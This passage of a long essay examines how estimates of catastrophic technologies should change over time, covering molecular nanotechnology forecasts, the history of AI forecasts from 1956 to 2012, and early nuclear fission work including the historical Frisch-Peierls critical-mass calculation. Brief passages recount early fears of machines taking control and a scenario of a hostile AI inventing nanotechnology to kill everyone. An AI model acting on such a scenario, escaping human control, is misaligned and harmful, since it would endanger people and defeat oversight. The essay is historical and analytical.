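Hilton reports that in 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 20–70% chance of being possible in principle. "Advanced nanotechnology" meant roughly a factory that could make a wide range of high-performance products cheaply and fast. Snodin called his estimates unstable.

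The 4–5% combines two routes. Snodin gave a 1–2% chance that the technology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. For the route through such AI, Snodin multiplied a 16% chance that it would arrive by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology was feasible, and a 40% chance that the AI would then lead to it by 2040:

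16% × 50% × 40% ≈ 3%

The 5% from 2008 is the chance of extinction by 2100, while the 1–2% from 2022 is the chance of arrival by 2040 along one route, so the lower figure doesn't show that the risk fell. The two sets of guesses are compatible. Snodin's median date of arrival, assuming that the technology is feasible, was 2110. If it has a 45% chance of being feasible, and a little under half of the feasible cases arrive by 2100, the chance of arrival by 2100 is about 20%. A 25% chance of extinction given arrival would then make the extinction risk 5%. That 25% seems high to me, but Snodin's arrival figures don't rule it out.

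### Ten months on diamond

The most direct evidence about progress comes from an attempt to build with diamond. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) traces what happened to the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, also wrote to Moriarty about the experiments. The collaboration planned to demonstrate single steps on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many assembly processes at once. It hoped to finish all three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

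Almost all the work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The pair bonds to the surface while it is still attached to the tool, so pulling the tool away must break the pair's bonds to the tool and leave its bonds to the surface intact. But the atoms have lower energy if they come away with the tool. In the simulation, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time. This is an example of Smalley's sticky-fingers problem. The group later ran a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool always worked, but titotal found that result hard to believe.

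Moriarty, who had been sceptical at Nottingham, led the only experimental team, which gave up on diamond after ten months. Experimenters could not tell whether a placement had worked, apparently because only one group had ever imaged the diamond surface in enough detail. The team moved to silicon and used a tip to operate a mechanical switch made of atoms, which was a real achievement but not a step in assembling anything. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s, and titotal found barely any mention of the subject in papers after 2013.

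The abandoned experiment is weak evidence that the chemistry is impossible, because the team never got far enough to test it. It is much better evidence about timing, because the schedule had allowed about twenty years for the first three stages and nobody had placed even one pair of carbon atoms on diamond. titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, Drexler's factories were at least sixty years away, if they ever came.

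Other kinds of nanotechnology did advance. Researchers learned to fold DNA into chosen shapes, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. Like the ribosome, these are wet, biological machines, so their success is only weak evidence that a dry factory could work.

### What forty empty years should do to an estimate

No such factory exists in 2026, forty years after *Engines of Creation*. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) worked out how a long wait like this should change a probability in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. In their example, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk and is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%.

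For a technology, let P be the initial probability that it is feasible. Assume that, if it is feasible, it is equally likely to arrive in any of n years. After i years without it, a feasible technology had a probability of (n − i)/n of staying away this long. An impossible one was certain to stay away. Bayes' rule then gives:

chance that it will still arrive = [P × (n − i)/n] ÷ [P × (n − i)/n + (1 − P)] = P(n − i) ÷ (n − Pi)

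Each remaining year is equally likely, so dividing by the n − i years left gives:

chance that it arrives next year = P ÷ (n − Pi)

Suppose a reader in 1986 gave the factories a 50% chance of being feasible and spread their arrival evenly over the fifty years to the end of 2035. That is equivalent to a hundred equally likely slots, one for each year and fifty marked "never". By the start of 2026, forty years have passed without the factories arriving. Sixty slots remain, and ten of them are years, so the chance that the factories will still arrive is 10/60, or 17%. The chance for the next year alone has risen from 1/100 (1.0%) to 1/60 (1.7%).

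People find this hard. None of the first 61 students gave correct numerical answers to the desk problem. Falk and colleagues then replaced "somewhere else" with two locked drawers, which work like the "never" slots, and a third of a new group solved it. Many of the others kept one of the two probabilities constant however many drawers were empty. Someone who still gives the factories a 50% chance after forty years makes the same mistake.

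However, the rise to 1.7% depends on the reader's strong assumption that the factories would come by the end of 2035 or never, which concentrates the remaining probability in ten years. Suppose instead that a feasible technology has a 2% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not yet arrived, with no deadline. Falk and colleagues compare this to a professor searching her drawers who forgets which ones she has opened. The chance that the factories will ever arrive then falls more slowly, to 31%, and the chance that they will arrive in the next year falls from 1.0% to 0.6%. This version seems more realistic for nanotechnology, since Snodin guessed that the field had come perhaps a tenth of the way in 35 years, which does not suggest that it must succeed in the next ten.

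Both calculations also assume that people made a serious effort every year. Falk and colleagues note that a searcher may miss a letter in a drawer they have opened, and a year with hardly any research is like a drawer that was barely searched. If people made a serious effort in only ten of the forty years, ninety slots remain and forty of them are years of effort, so the chance that the technology eventually arrives is 40/90, or 44%.

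But if serious effort continues at the past rate of one year in four, those forty years of effort would take 160 calendar years. The table compares the cases, all starting from 50%.

| How the forty years count | Chance of ever arriving | Chance in the next year | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forty, with a deadline of 2035 | 17% | 1.7% | 17% |
| All forty, with no deadline | 31% | 0.6% | 12% |
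| Only ten, and effort stays low | 44% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Only ten, and full effort starts in 2026 | 44% | 1.1% | 27% |

Compared with the 2035 deadline, the claim that nobody tried makes eventual arrival more likely but arrival by 2050 less likely, unless somebody starts trying. Supporters of the technology use a lack of funding to explain away the stall. That explanation is mildly reassuring about the risk by 2050, but it also means the estimate should rise sharply if a large research programme is announced.

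### Too hard, or starved of money?

Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that the world was spending about $1 million a year on atomically precise manufacturing. He said scientists who worked on it had faced limits on their careers since the mid-1990s, partly because leaders of the wider nanotechnology industry feared that talk of its dangers would cost them government money. The US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its nanotechnology programme in 2015, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort on molecular factories.

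Drexler gave a similar account in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). He described pressure in Washington first to prevent the 2006 National Research Council study and then to make it negative. The study's executive summary left out the committee's recommendation to fund experiments. An industry-backed plan for developing the technology had little visible effect in 2007. Drexler has an obvious interest in this account, though the small budgets support it.

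Jones disagreed, and thought progress had been slow mainly because the science was hard. He estimated that funders had spent around £1 billion on scanning tunnelling microscopy, which the diamond route depends on. Investors had backed the early work on moving atoms but withdrew when it did not produce the advances they hoped for.

The figures of $1 million a year and £1 billion in total differ because Phoenix counted work aimed at building factories, while Jones counted work on an instrument that such a project would need, though most of that work had other goals. Improving a microscope does not test whether anyone can build a factory with it. But if £1 billion of microscope research had made it easy to place atoms in three dimensions, someone would probably have noticed.

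Funding may also have been low partly because the work was difficult. If investors left because early results were poor, the unproductive years that followed are still some evidence of that difficulty, and counting only ten of the forty is too few. Counting twenty gives 38%. But even Jones, the leading sceptic, thought the field had options left. He believed that about £10 million a year for ten years would probably bring progress, especially with soft, biological materials.

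A forecaster can excuse a failed forecast by deciding afterwards that years without serious effort did not count. One way to guard against this is to say in advance what would count as serious effort, such as a certain budget or number of laboratories. Drexler came close to doing so when he said it would be hard to rule out success within ten years of starting a well-funded and well-organised programme. Nobody started one, so the claim remains untested.

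He also said, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), that he did not expect factories within the next ten years, and none was built. Since the technology's leading advocate and its critics all expected this, those ten years without factories should have changed estimates much less than the earlier years without them.

### Which causes justify a lower estimate

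The lack of progress is the strongest reason for the fall in estimates. It justifies a lower probability that the factories will be built, especially soon, but it is only weak evidence that they are impossible.

The change in the threat model justifies a lower estimate of the danger from accidents. Accidents made up only about a tenth of the extinction risk from nanotechnology in the 2008 survey, so anyone who agreed with the survey's estimates should have lowered their overall estimate only slightly. People whose main fear was grey goo should have lowered theirs much more, although the same revision drew attention to weapons and might have raised their estimate of that danger.

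The shift of attention to AI does not justify a lower probability of a nanotechnology catastrophe. A researcher who leaves nanotechnology for AI may have learned that AI is more urgent without learning anything about molecular factories. Hilton has good reasons for giving nanotechnology low priority. Other problems offer more concrete ways to help, and people can wait because warning signs will very likely appear before the technology does. Phoenix was less sure that there would be a warning, because a secret government project might not give one. Hilton's reasons support doing less work now, and they would apply even if the risk had stayed the same. Neglect can also affect the risk. With fewer people developing the technology, it should arrive later, but if nobody is preparing defences, it will be more dangerous when it does.

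The view that nanotechnology would follow from advanced AI has the strangest effect. Hilton suggests that if automated research produces the technology, work done on it beforehand may turn out to be irrelevant. That is a sensible reason to stop studying nanotechnology separately, but it is also a reason to think that the technology is more likely to arrive. A reader who puts transformative AI by 2040 at 80%, and keeps Snodin's other two numbers, gets:

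80% × 50% × 40% = 16%

This is more than three times Snodin's total for both routes, and it might be too low, since earlier AI would leave more years for the work. But titotal gives reasons to think the 40% is too high. Good chemical simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers, laboratories must order parts and prepare samples, and researchers must work out why experiments failed. titotal's judgement covered roughly the following decade and assumed no explosive growth in AI's abilities. It also relied on what AI could do for a physicist in 2023, mostly help with code and paperwork, so it deserves less weight now.

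Forecasters may also have moved some of the risk they had counted under nanotechnology to AI. titotal was responding to a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a hostile AI invents molecular nanotechnology and uses it to kill everyone. A participant in the 2008 survey who expected this could have counted it under nanotechnology weapons, superintelligent AI, or both. If they first counted it under nanotechnology and later only under AI, their nanotechnology estimate would fall even if they still thought the disaster just as likely.

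## Artificial intelligence from 1956 to 2012: a long stall that ended

Artificial intelligence (AI) also missed its first deadlines by decades, but then recovered. Researchers founded the field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and several of them expected machines to match human intelligence within about twenty years. By the mid-1970s most had dropped that schedule. In 2012 a neural network, a kind of program that funders had largely given up on around 1970, won an important contest by a wide margin, and AI has advanced quickly since. Anyone who had taken the stall as a sign that thinking machines would never arrive was wrong. One visible difference from nanotechnology was that computers kept getting faster throughout the stall.

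### Early fears and forecasts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. A year later he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop a fast machine in time, so they had better be sure the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

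Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the early forecasts in their original context. The table includes several of them, along with Turing's.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing: in about fifty years, a computer will fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes | Missed |
| 1957 | Herbert Simon: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
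| 1960 | Simon: machines will be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years | Missed |
| 1962 | Good: an intelligence explosion in 1978 | Missed |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky: the problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Too vague to score |
| 1970 | Good: a machine that surpasses every person around 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his predicted date by sixteen years. Simon's 1960 forecast was less bold than it looks, since he still expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from old forecasts because they are often too imprecise to judge. Minsky's forecast is an example.

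One of the most quoted forecasts of the period may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had serious errors elsewhere. It described a robot that could travel about the moon for months, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor.

Most researchers made no public forecast, and they seem to have been more cautious than those who did. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in or near the field. Only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty. Michie also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that about half of those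 who answered thought this risk was negligible, while most of the others called it substantial. The disappointments that followed were about when such machines would arrive, so they gave neither group much reason to change its mind about what the machines would do.

### The disappointments of 1966 to 1973

Machine translation failed first. In 1966 an American committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would soon, and the US government cancelled funding for the research. The programs relied on dictionaries and grammar, but Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had written in 1963 that a good translation program would need at least a primitive notion of what the text meant, and that achieving this might take a long time.

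Neural networks came next. These are programs made of many simple units, joined by connections whose strengths the program adjusts as it learns from examples. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks, with a single layer of adjustable connections, cannot do certain easy tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody yet had a good way to train them. Funding for all neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. The proof was sound, unlike Smalley's argument about fingers, but in both cases people treated an objection to one design as an objection to a whole technology.

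The broadest attack on the field came from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked outside it. The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, had asked him for an independent opinion, and it published his survey with comments by other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion". A program with thirty choices at every step must consider 729 million sequences to look six steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two steps further, so faster machines alone barely help. Programs worked when their programmers supplied detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject, but a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever."

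John McCarthy replied in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed many methods for reducing it. He thought a few people had invented flawed general schemes for solving any problem, then published dates that depended on those schemes being right. This seems the better diagnosis, because it explains the missed dates without implying that every future scheme must fail.

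Lighthill thought that machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, and that programs could learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary, such as the ten digits. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes machines that read handwriting to sort mail, and a 1992 program that had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings to recognise several thousand words from any English speaker. But Lighthill also reported a general view that no program would learn for itself across a large body of knowledge before 2000, which was about right.

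The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, and the American military cut its funding too. Historians disagree about how severe this first "AI winter" was. Muehlhauser reports that Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field throughout, remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

### Expert systems

The AI boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, which apply hundreds or thousands of rules that programmers write after interviewing human specialists. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

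Older researchers were uneasy, and at a panel in 1984 Drew McDermott warned colleagues that inflated hopes could bring on an "AI Winter". The market for the specialised computers that ran many of the programs collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became good enough to replace them. Many companies also found that the rules were expensive to keep up to date and failed in situations their authors had not foreseen. Japan's ten-year project to build intelligent computers ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

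This was strong evidence that people could not build a general intelligence by writing down everything it needed to know, but only weak evidence about machines that learn for themselves. Hardly anyone had expected expert systems to lead to human-level AI. In the largest collection of forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three published from 1971 to 1992, all based on the growth of computing power. A forecaster who had not raised the probability of human-level AI during the boom had little reason to lower it after the collapse.

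### Forecasts from computing power

Two of those three forecasts came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes:

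1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which he put at 1,000 MIPS. The trend in computer prices suggested that a $1,000 machine would reach this level in the 2020s.

The brain may not work like a stack of retinas, so Moravec's estimate of its computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But he thought computers were doubling in power every year, and at that rate a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. This helps explain why his date was so stable. His 1988 book had already predicted that a personal computer would match the power of a brain in about forty years. The 2020s turned out to be a good guess for much intellectual work, although the computers that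 do it are in data centres rather than on desks.

Computers kept improving during the AI winters because AI researchers were a tiny part of the market. Banks, engineers and, later, households bought computers for other purposes, and any manufacturer that fell behind lost sales. From 1940 to 1980, the amount of computing a given sum could buy rose a millionfold.

Moravec estimated that computers became 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Researchers had used the gains to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Their computers cost millions of dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 a few years later, but ran at roughly the same speed. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could do the same work, so prices had little further to fall. The power available to each program then began to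 double every year, and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

### How neural networks recovered

In the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. After each mistake, the program works backwards from the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, then adjusts each one slightly. The method needed many examples and a lot of arithmetic, so for years it worked well only on small problems such as reading digits.

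Most experts still expected a long wait. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of the 123 voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

Six years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an annual contest to identify objects in photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics chips made for video games. Each entry had five guesses per picture. The network missed 15% of the pictures, and the next-best entry missed 26%. Training took about five days and roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. A 1-MIPS computer would have needed about 16,000 years to perform them, so researchers in 1975 could have had the right idea and still seen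 no sign that it worked.

### Scoring the forecasts

A common joke is that human-level AI has always been twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this claim on 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Of those 95, 34 (36%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The share was 34% for predictions labelled as expert and 39% for the rest, and they concluded that experts had added nothing.

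That comparison of experts with others was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert judgement or on something else, such as a model. Good and Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working directly on general AI, 54% named a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else. The groups did differ, but they are small, and the percentages do not show which group was more accurate.

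Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the whole set, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably repeating old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection effect. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000 could have failed, but one for 2040 could not, so any list of failures will contain too many short-range predictions.

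A forecaster can reasonably say, year after year, that AI is twenty years away. Someone who thinks AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in any year will always give it even odds of arriving within twenty years. But public forecasts do seem biased toward early dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, contains dates roughly a decade sooner than similar people gave in surveys, probably because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them.

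### Stalled results and stalled inputs

How much a stall in results should lower an estimate depends on what is happening to the inputs the technology needs. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 thinks there is a 60% chance that enough computing power will eventually produce human-level AI, and that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the twelve tenfold steps above 1 MIPS. Each step then gets 5%, and "never" gets 40%. The steps are like the drawers in the desk problem, except that researchers can open a drawer only when they have a fast enough computer.

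| Computing power for AI up to 1990 | Computing power for AI by 2030 | Chance of AI by 2030 | Chance of AI ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at 1 MIPS, while other computers improve | 100 million MIPS | 40% | 60% |
| Grows to 100,000 MIPS, without success | 100 million MIPS | 20% | 47% |
| Stuck at 1 MIPS, and no computers improve | 1 MIPS | 0% | 60%, if growth resumes |

The first row is Moravec's account of what happened. In thirty years of failure at 1 MIPS, researchers had tested none of the twelve steps, and eight would become testable by 2030. If AI programs had used all the growth in computing and still failed, as in the second row, the forecaster should have become more doubtful. But the chance of success by 2030 would still have been much higher than in the third row, where results and inputs both stalled.

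The calculation would not have justified keeping Simon's forecasts. Someone who believed that the computers of 1960 were already powerful enough should have taken the failures of the next twenty years as strong evidence against that belief.

Molecular nanotechnology is closer to the third row. It needed a growing list of reliable reactions, and tools that could place atoms in three dimensions, but nobody could extrapolate progress in either. Scanning microscopes attracted about £1 billion for other purposes but did not steadily get better at building things. The stall therefore justified a large cut in the estimated chance of molecular factories by 2050, and a smaller cut in the estimated chance that anyone would ever build them.

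### Choosing the input in advance

It is easier now than it was in 1985 to say that computing power was the input to watch. A forecaster then could have chosen investment in AI companies, which was soaring, or the number of rules in expert systems. Lighthill had argued that computing power hardly mattered. Armstrong and Sotala object that forecasts like Moravec's work only if AI requires no new insights, which forecasters often fail to show. Backpropagation was arguably such an insight.

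Experts still had not settled the question when the stall ended. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. About 40% chose neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets, the three elements that the winning network of 2012 had combined.

Moravec did, however, choose computing power long before the recovery, and some evidence supported the choice at the time. Chess was the main public exception to the freeze, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s while most of AI stood still. Robot vision showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with programs able to follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. Chess is weaker evidence than it looks,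 since it rewards fast search more than most tasks do, but together these cases gave a forecaster in 1990 reason to think that more computing would improve results elsewhere.

The objection is a good reason to be less confident in a chosen input, but not to ignore that input. Suppose the forecaster in 1990 thinks there is a 50% chance that computing power is what AI lacks, and puts the chance of success by 2030 at 40% if so and 4% otherwise. The overall chance of success by 2030 is then 50% × 40% + 50% × 4% = 22%, about half the figure in the table's first row but far above zero.

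Supporters of molecular nanotechnology could make a similar argument today, since the computing power available for simulating chemistry has also grown enormously. To make it as strong as Moravec's, they would need to show that better simulations have led to better laboratory results. The one experimental team working on diamond gave up after ten months.

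## Nuclear fission from 1933 to 1945: a dismissed weapon that arrived

In September 1933 the leading nuclear physicist of the day ridiculed hopes of using the energy in atoms. Twelve years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with fission bombs. Between those dates, anyone estimating the danger had good reason to revise their estimate several times. One of the largest revisions should have come in March 1940, before anyone had built any part of a bomb factory. That month, two physicists in Birmingham calculated that a bomb needed only about a kilogram of material, compared with the 40 tonnes in the first published estimate.

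### What Rutherford dismissed

Ernest Rutherford directed the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where two colleagues had split lithium nuclei in 1932 by firing protons at them. Protons are the electrically charged particles in a nucleus, the core of an atom. Each split released about 17 times the energy of a fast proton, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. The process therefore used roughly six million times as much energy as it released.

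Rutherford's full remark, quoted in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), was that anyone who said people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. This was true, and much narrower than Smalley's "never". But the qualification soon disappeared. In *Splitting the Atom* (1933), New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian told readers that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

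Many people at the time feared an accident more than a weapon, much as people later feared grey goo. They imagined an experiment setting off a reaction that consumed the whole planet. Rutherford told a friend that if this were feasible, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". His argument is a good one for ordinary matter, which has had billions of years to explode, but it doesn't apply to arrangements of matter that nature never produces, such as a bomb.

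Rutherford's remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London. Szilard thought of using neutrons, the nuclear particles that have no charge and so can enter a nucleus without being repelled. If some element absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could release four, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent on this *chain reaction* in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Also in 1934, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau identified the discovery to watch for in a conditional forecast. He said that if somebody found a neutron reaction that released more neutrons, "one is all set."

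For four years nobody found one. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, said in 1936 that the goal seemed to become more remote as knowledge advanced. Szilard tested the last promising candidate, indium, without success, and on 21 December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

### Fermi's ten per cent

That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split into two large pieces, a process Frisch named *fission*. Each split released about 200 million electronvolts, while the most energetic chemical reactions release a few electronvolts. According to Badash and colleagues, earlier optimists had all hoped to improve known processes, and nobody had expected a nucleus to break this way. Szilard cabled London on 26 January 1939 to keep the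 patent.

A chain reaction now depended on whether fission released enough neutrons. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results secret in case it did. Enrico Fermi, who had recently moved from Rome to Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and put the chance at ten per cent when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if "we may die of it".

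Rabi accepted Fermi's estimate for the sake of argument and objected to his conclusion about what to do. But the estimate looks low even on the evidence available in January 1939. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones, so the fragments of a split nucleus start out with excess neutrons. Szilard saw this at once, and Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist at Berkeley, suggested within minutes of seeing the experiment that fission should release neutrons.

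There were also reasons to doubt that a chain reaction was possible. The fragments might have lost their surplus neutrons by turning them into protons instead of releasing them. Frisch thought the survival of uranium deposits showed that fission released too few neutrons. This repeated Rutherford's ancient-planet argument and had the same gap. Even odds on a chain reaction would have been reasonable.

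On the afternoon of 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected neutrons released by fission, using radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. Teams in New York and Paris soon reported averages of 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. Fermi later said that a slightly higher or lower number might have decided whether a chain reaction was possible.

Suppose an observer thought there was a 20% chance of a bomb by 1950 if fission released enough neutrons, and no chance if it released too few. With even odds of enough neutrons, the estimate before the experiment should have been 10%, and the result should have doubled it. With Fermi's 10% chance of enough neutrons, the estimate should have been 2%, and the result should have raised it tenfold. Both revisions are consistent. The result alone doesn't show that Fermi's figure was too low, since things with a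 10% chance sometimes happen. The reasoning about the fragments is better evidence that his figure was too low.

### From tonnes to a kilogram

A lump of uranium produces neutrons throughout its volume but loses them through its surface. As the lump grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The *critical mass* is the mass at which the neutrons produced balance those lost. A chain reaction dies out below this mass and grows above it.

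In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published the first numerical estimate of how much uranium a chain reaction would need. Reed's paper *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality* gives the figure as about 40 tonnes of ordinary uranium oxide, or 12 tonnes with a surrounding layer to reflect escaping neutrons. This was too optimistic for a bomb, because ordinary uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Bohr had argued that slow neutrons split only the lighter form, uranium-235, which makes up the other 0.7%. The two are chemically almost identical, so separating them is very hard. In April 1939 Bohr told colleagues that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country", and he thought this ruled it out.

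Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, worked out a general formula for the critical size that summer. He hesitated to publish it, but went ahead because he decided that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that nobody would separate much uranium-235. The paper appeared in October 1939 without numbers, because nobody had reliable values to put in.

Early in 1940 Frisch, who had also come to Birmingham, asked Peierls what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. Their answer, which Frisch and Peierls (1940) set out in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, rested on how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They put this at 2.6 centimetres, and the formula gave a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance:

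radius = 0.8 × 2.6 cm ≈ 2.1 cm

mass = 4/3 × π × 2.1³ × 15 grams per cubic centimetre ≈ 600 grams

Frisch and Peierls suggested using about one kilogram of uranium-235 for a bomb. Most earlier schemes slowed the neutrons to make them more likely to cause fission, but a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would blow itself apart before releasing much energy. Frisch and Peierls explained that fast neutrons could sustain the chain reaction in pure uranium-235. The reaction would then run tens of thousands of times faster and release much more energy before the bomb blew apart.

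The physics was sound, but the mass was far too low:

| Date | Material | Estimated critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Ordinary uranium oxide | 40 tonnes |
| March 1940 | Uranium-235 | 0.6 kg |
| July 1941 | Uranium-235 | 9 kg |
| Modern value | Uranium-235 | about 46 kg |

The error came from the *cross-section*, the effective size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Frisch and Peierls guessed it from theory. Reed's *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* puts the true value at about an eighth of their guess. Making the target eight times too large makes the estimated critical radius eight times too small and the estimated mass about 500 times too small. But they also ignored neutrons that bounce off nuclei without splitting them, which stay in the lump longer. This omission partly cancelled the first error, so their estimate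 of the mass was about 75 times too small.

Historians of physics disagree about how reasonable the guess at the fission cross-section was. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls it an invention, twenty times the value known in 1940. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, defends it as not unreasonable at the time. The guess mattered because the same calculation gives a critical mass of nearly five tonnes if the cross-section is a twentieth as large.

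### Progress without a factory

The amount of uranium-235 that people thought a bomb needed fell, although the true critical mass was the same in 1940 as in 1933. The lower estimate brought the bomb closer, as a faster production process would have, because the time to make the first bomb is roughly the amount required divided by the daily output. Frisch and Peierls imagined a plant of 100,000 separating tubes that would produce 100 grams a day. Such a plant would take 27 years to make a tonne of uranium-235, about 15 months to make the true critical mass of 46 kilograms, and ten days to make one kilogram.

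A forecaster who watched only production would have missed this, because the supply of uranium-235 stayed close to zero while the estimate of how much a bomb required fell sharply. Moravec forecast AI in a similar way, by tracking the growth of computing power against a fixed requirement.

Frisch and Peierls were also wrong about the plant. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that German chemists tried the same tubes on uranium and gave up in 1941 because the tubes separated it so poorly. A similar American plant raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.7% to 0.86%. Both of Frisch and Peierls's large errors made the bomb look easier to build, but their conclusion held because even 46 kilograms was light enough to carry by air and there were other ways to separate uranium.

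Bohr was nearly right about how much effort a bomb would take, but he wrongly assumed that no country would make that effort. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, spent about $2 billion and employed some 485,000 people, about one in 250 Americans. By the end of the war, its uranium plants were using almost 1% of the country's electricity.

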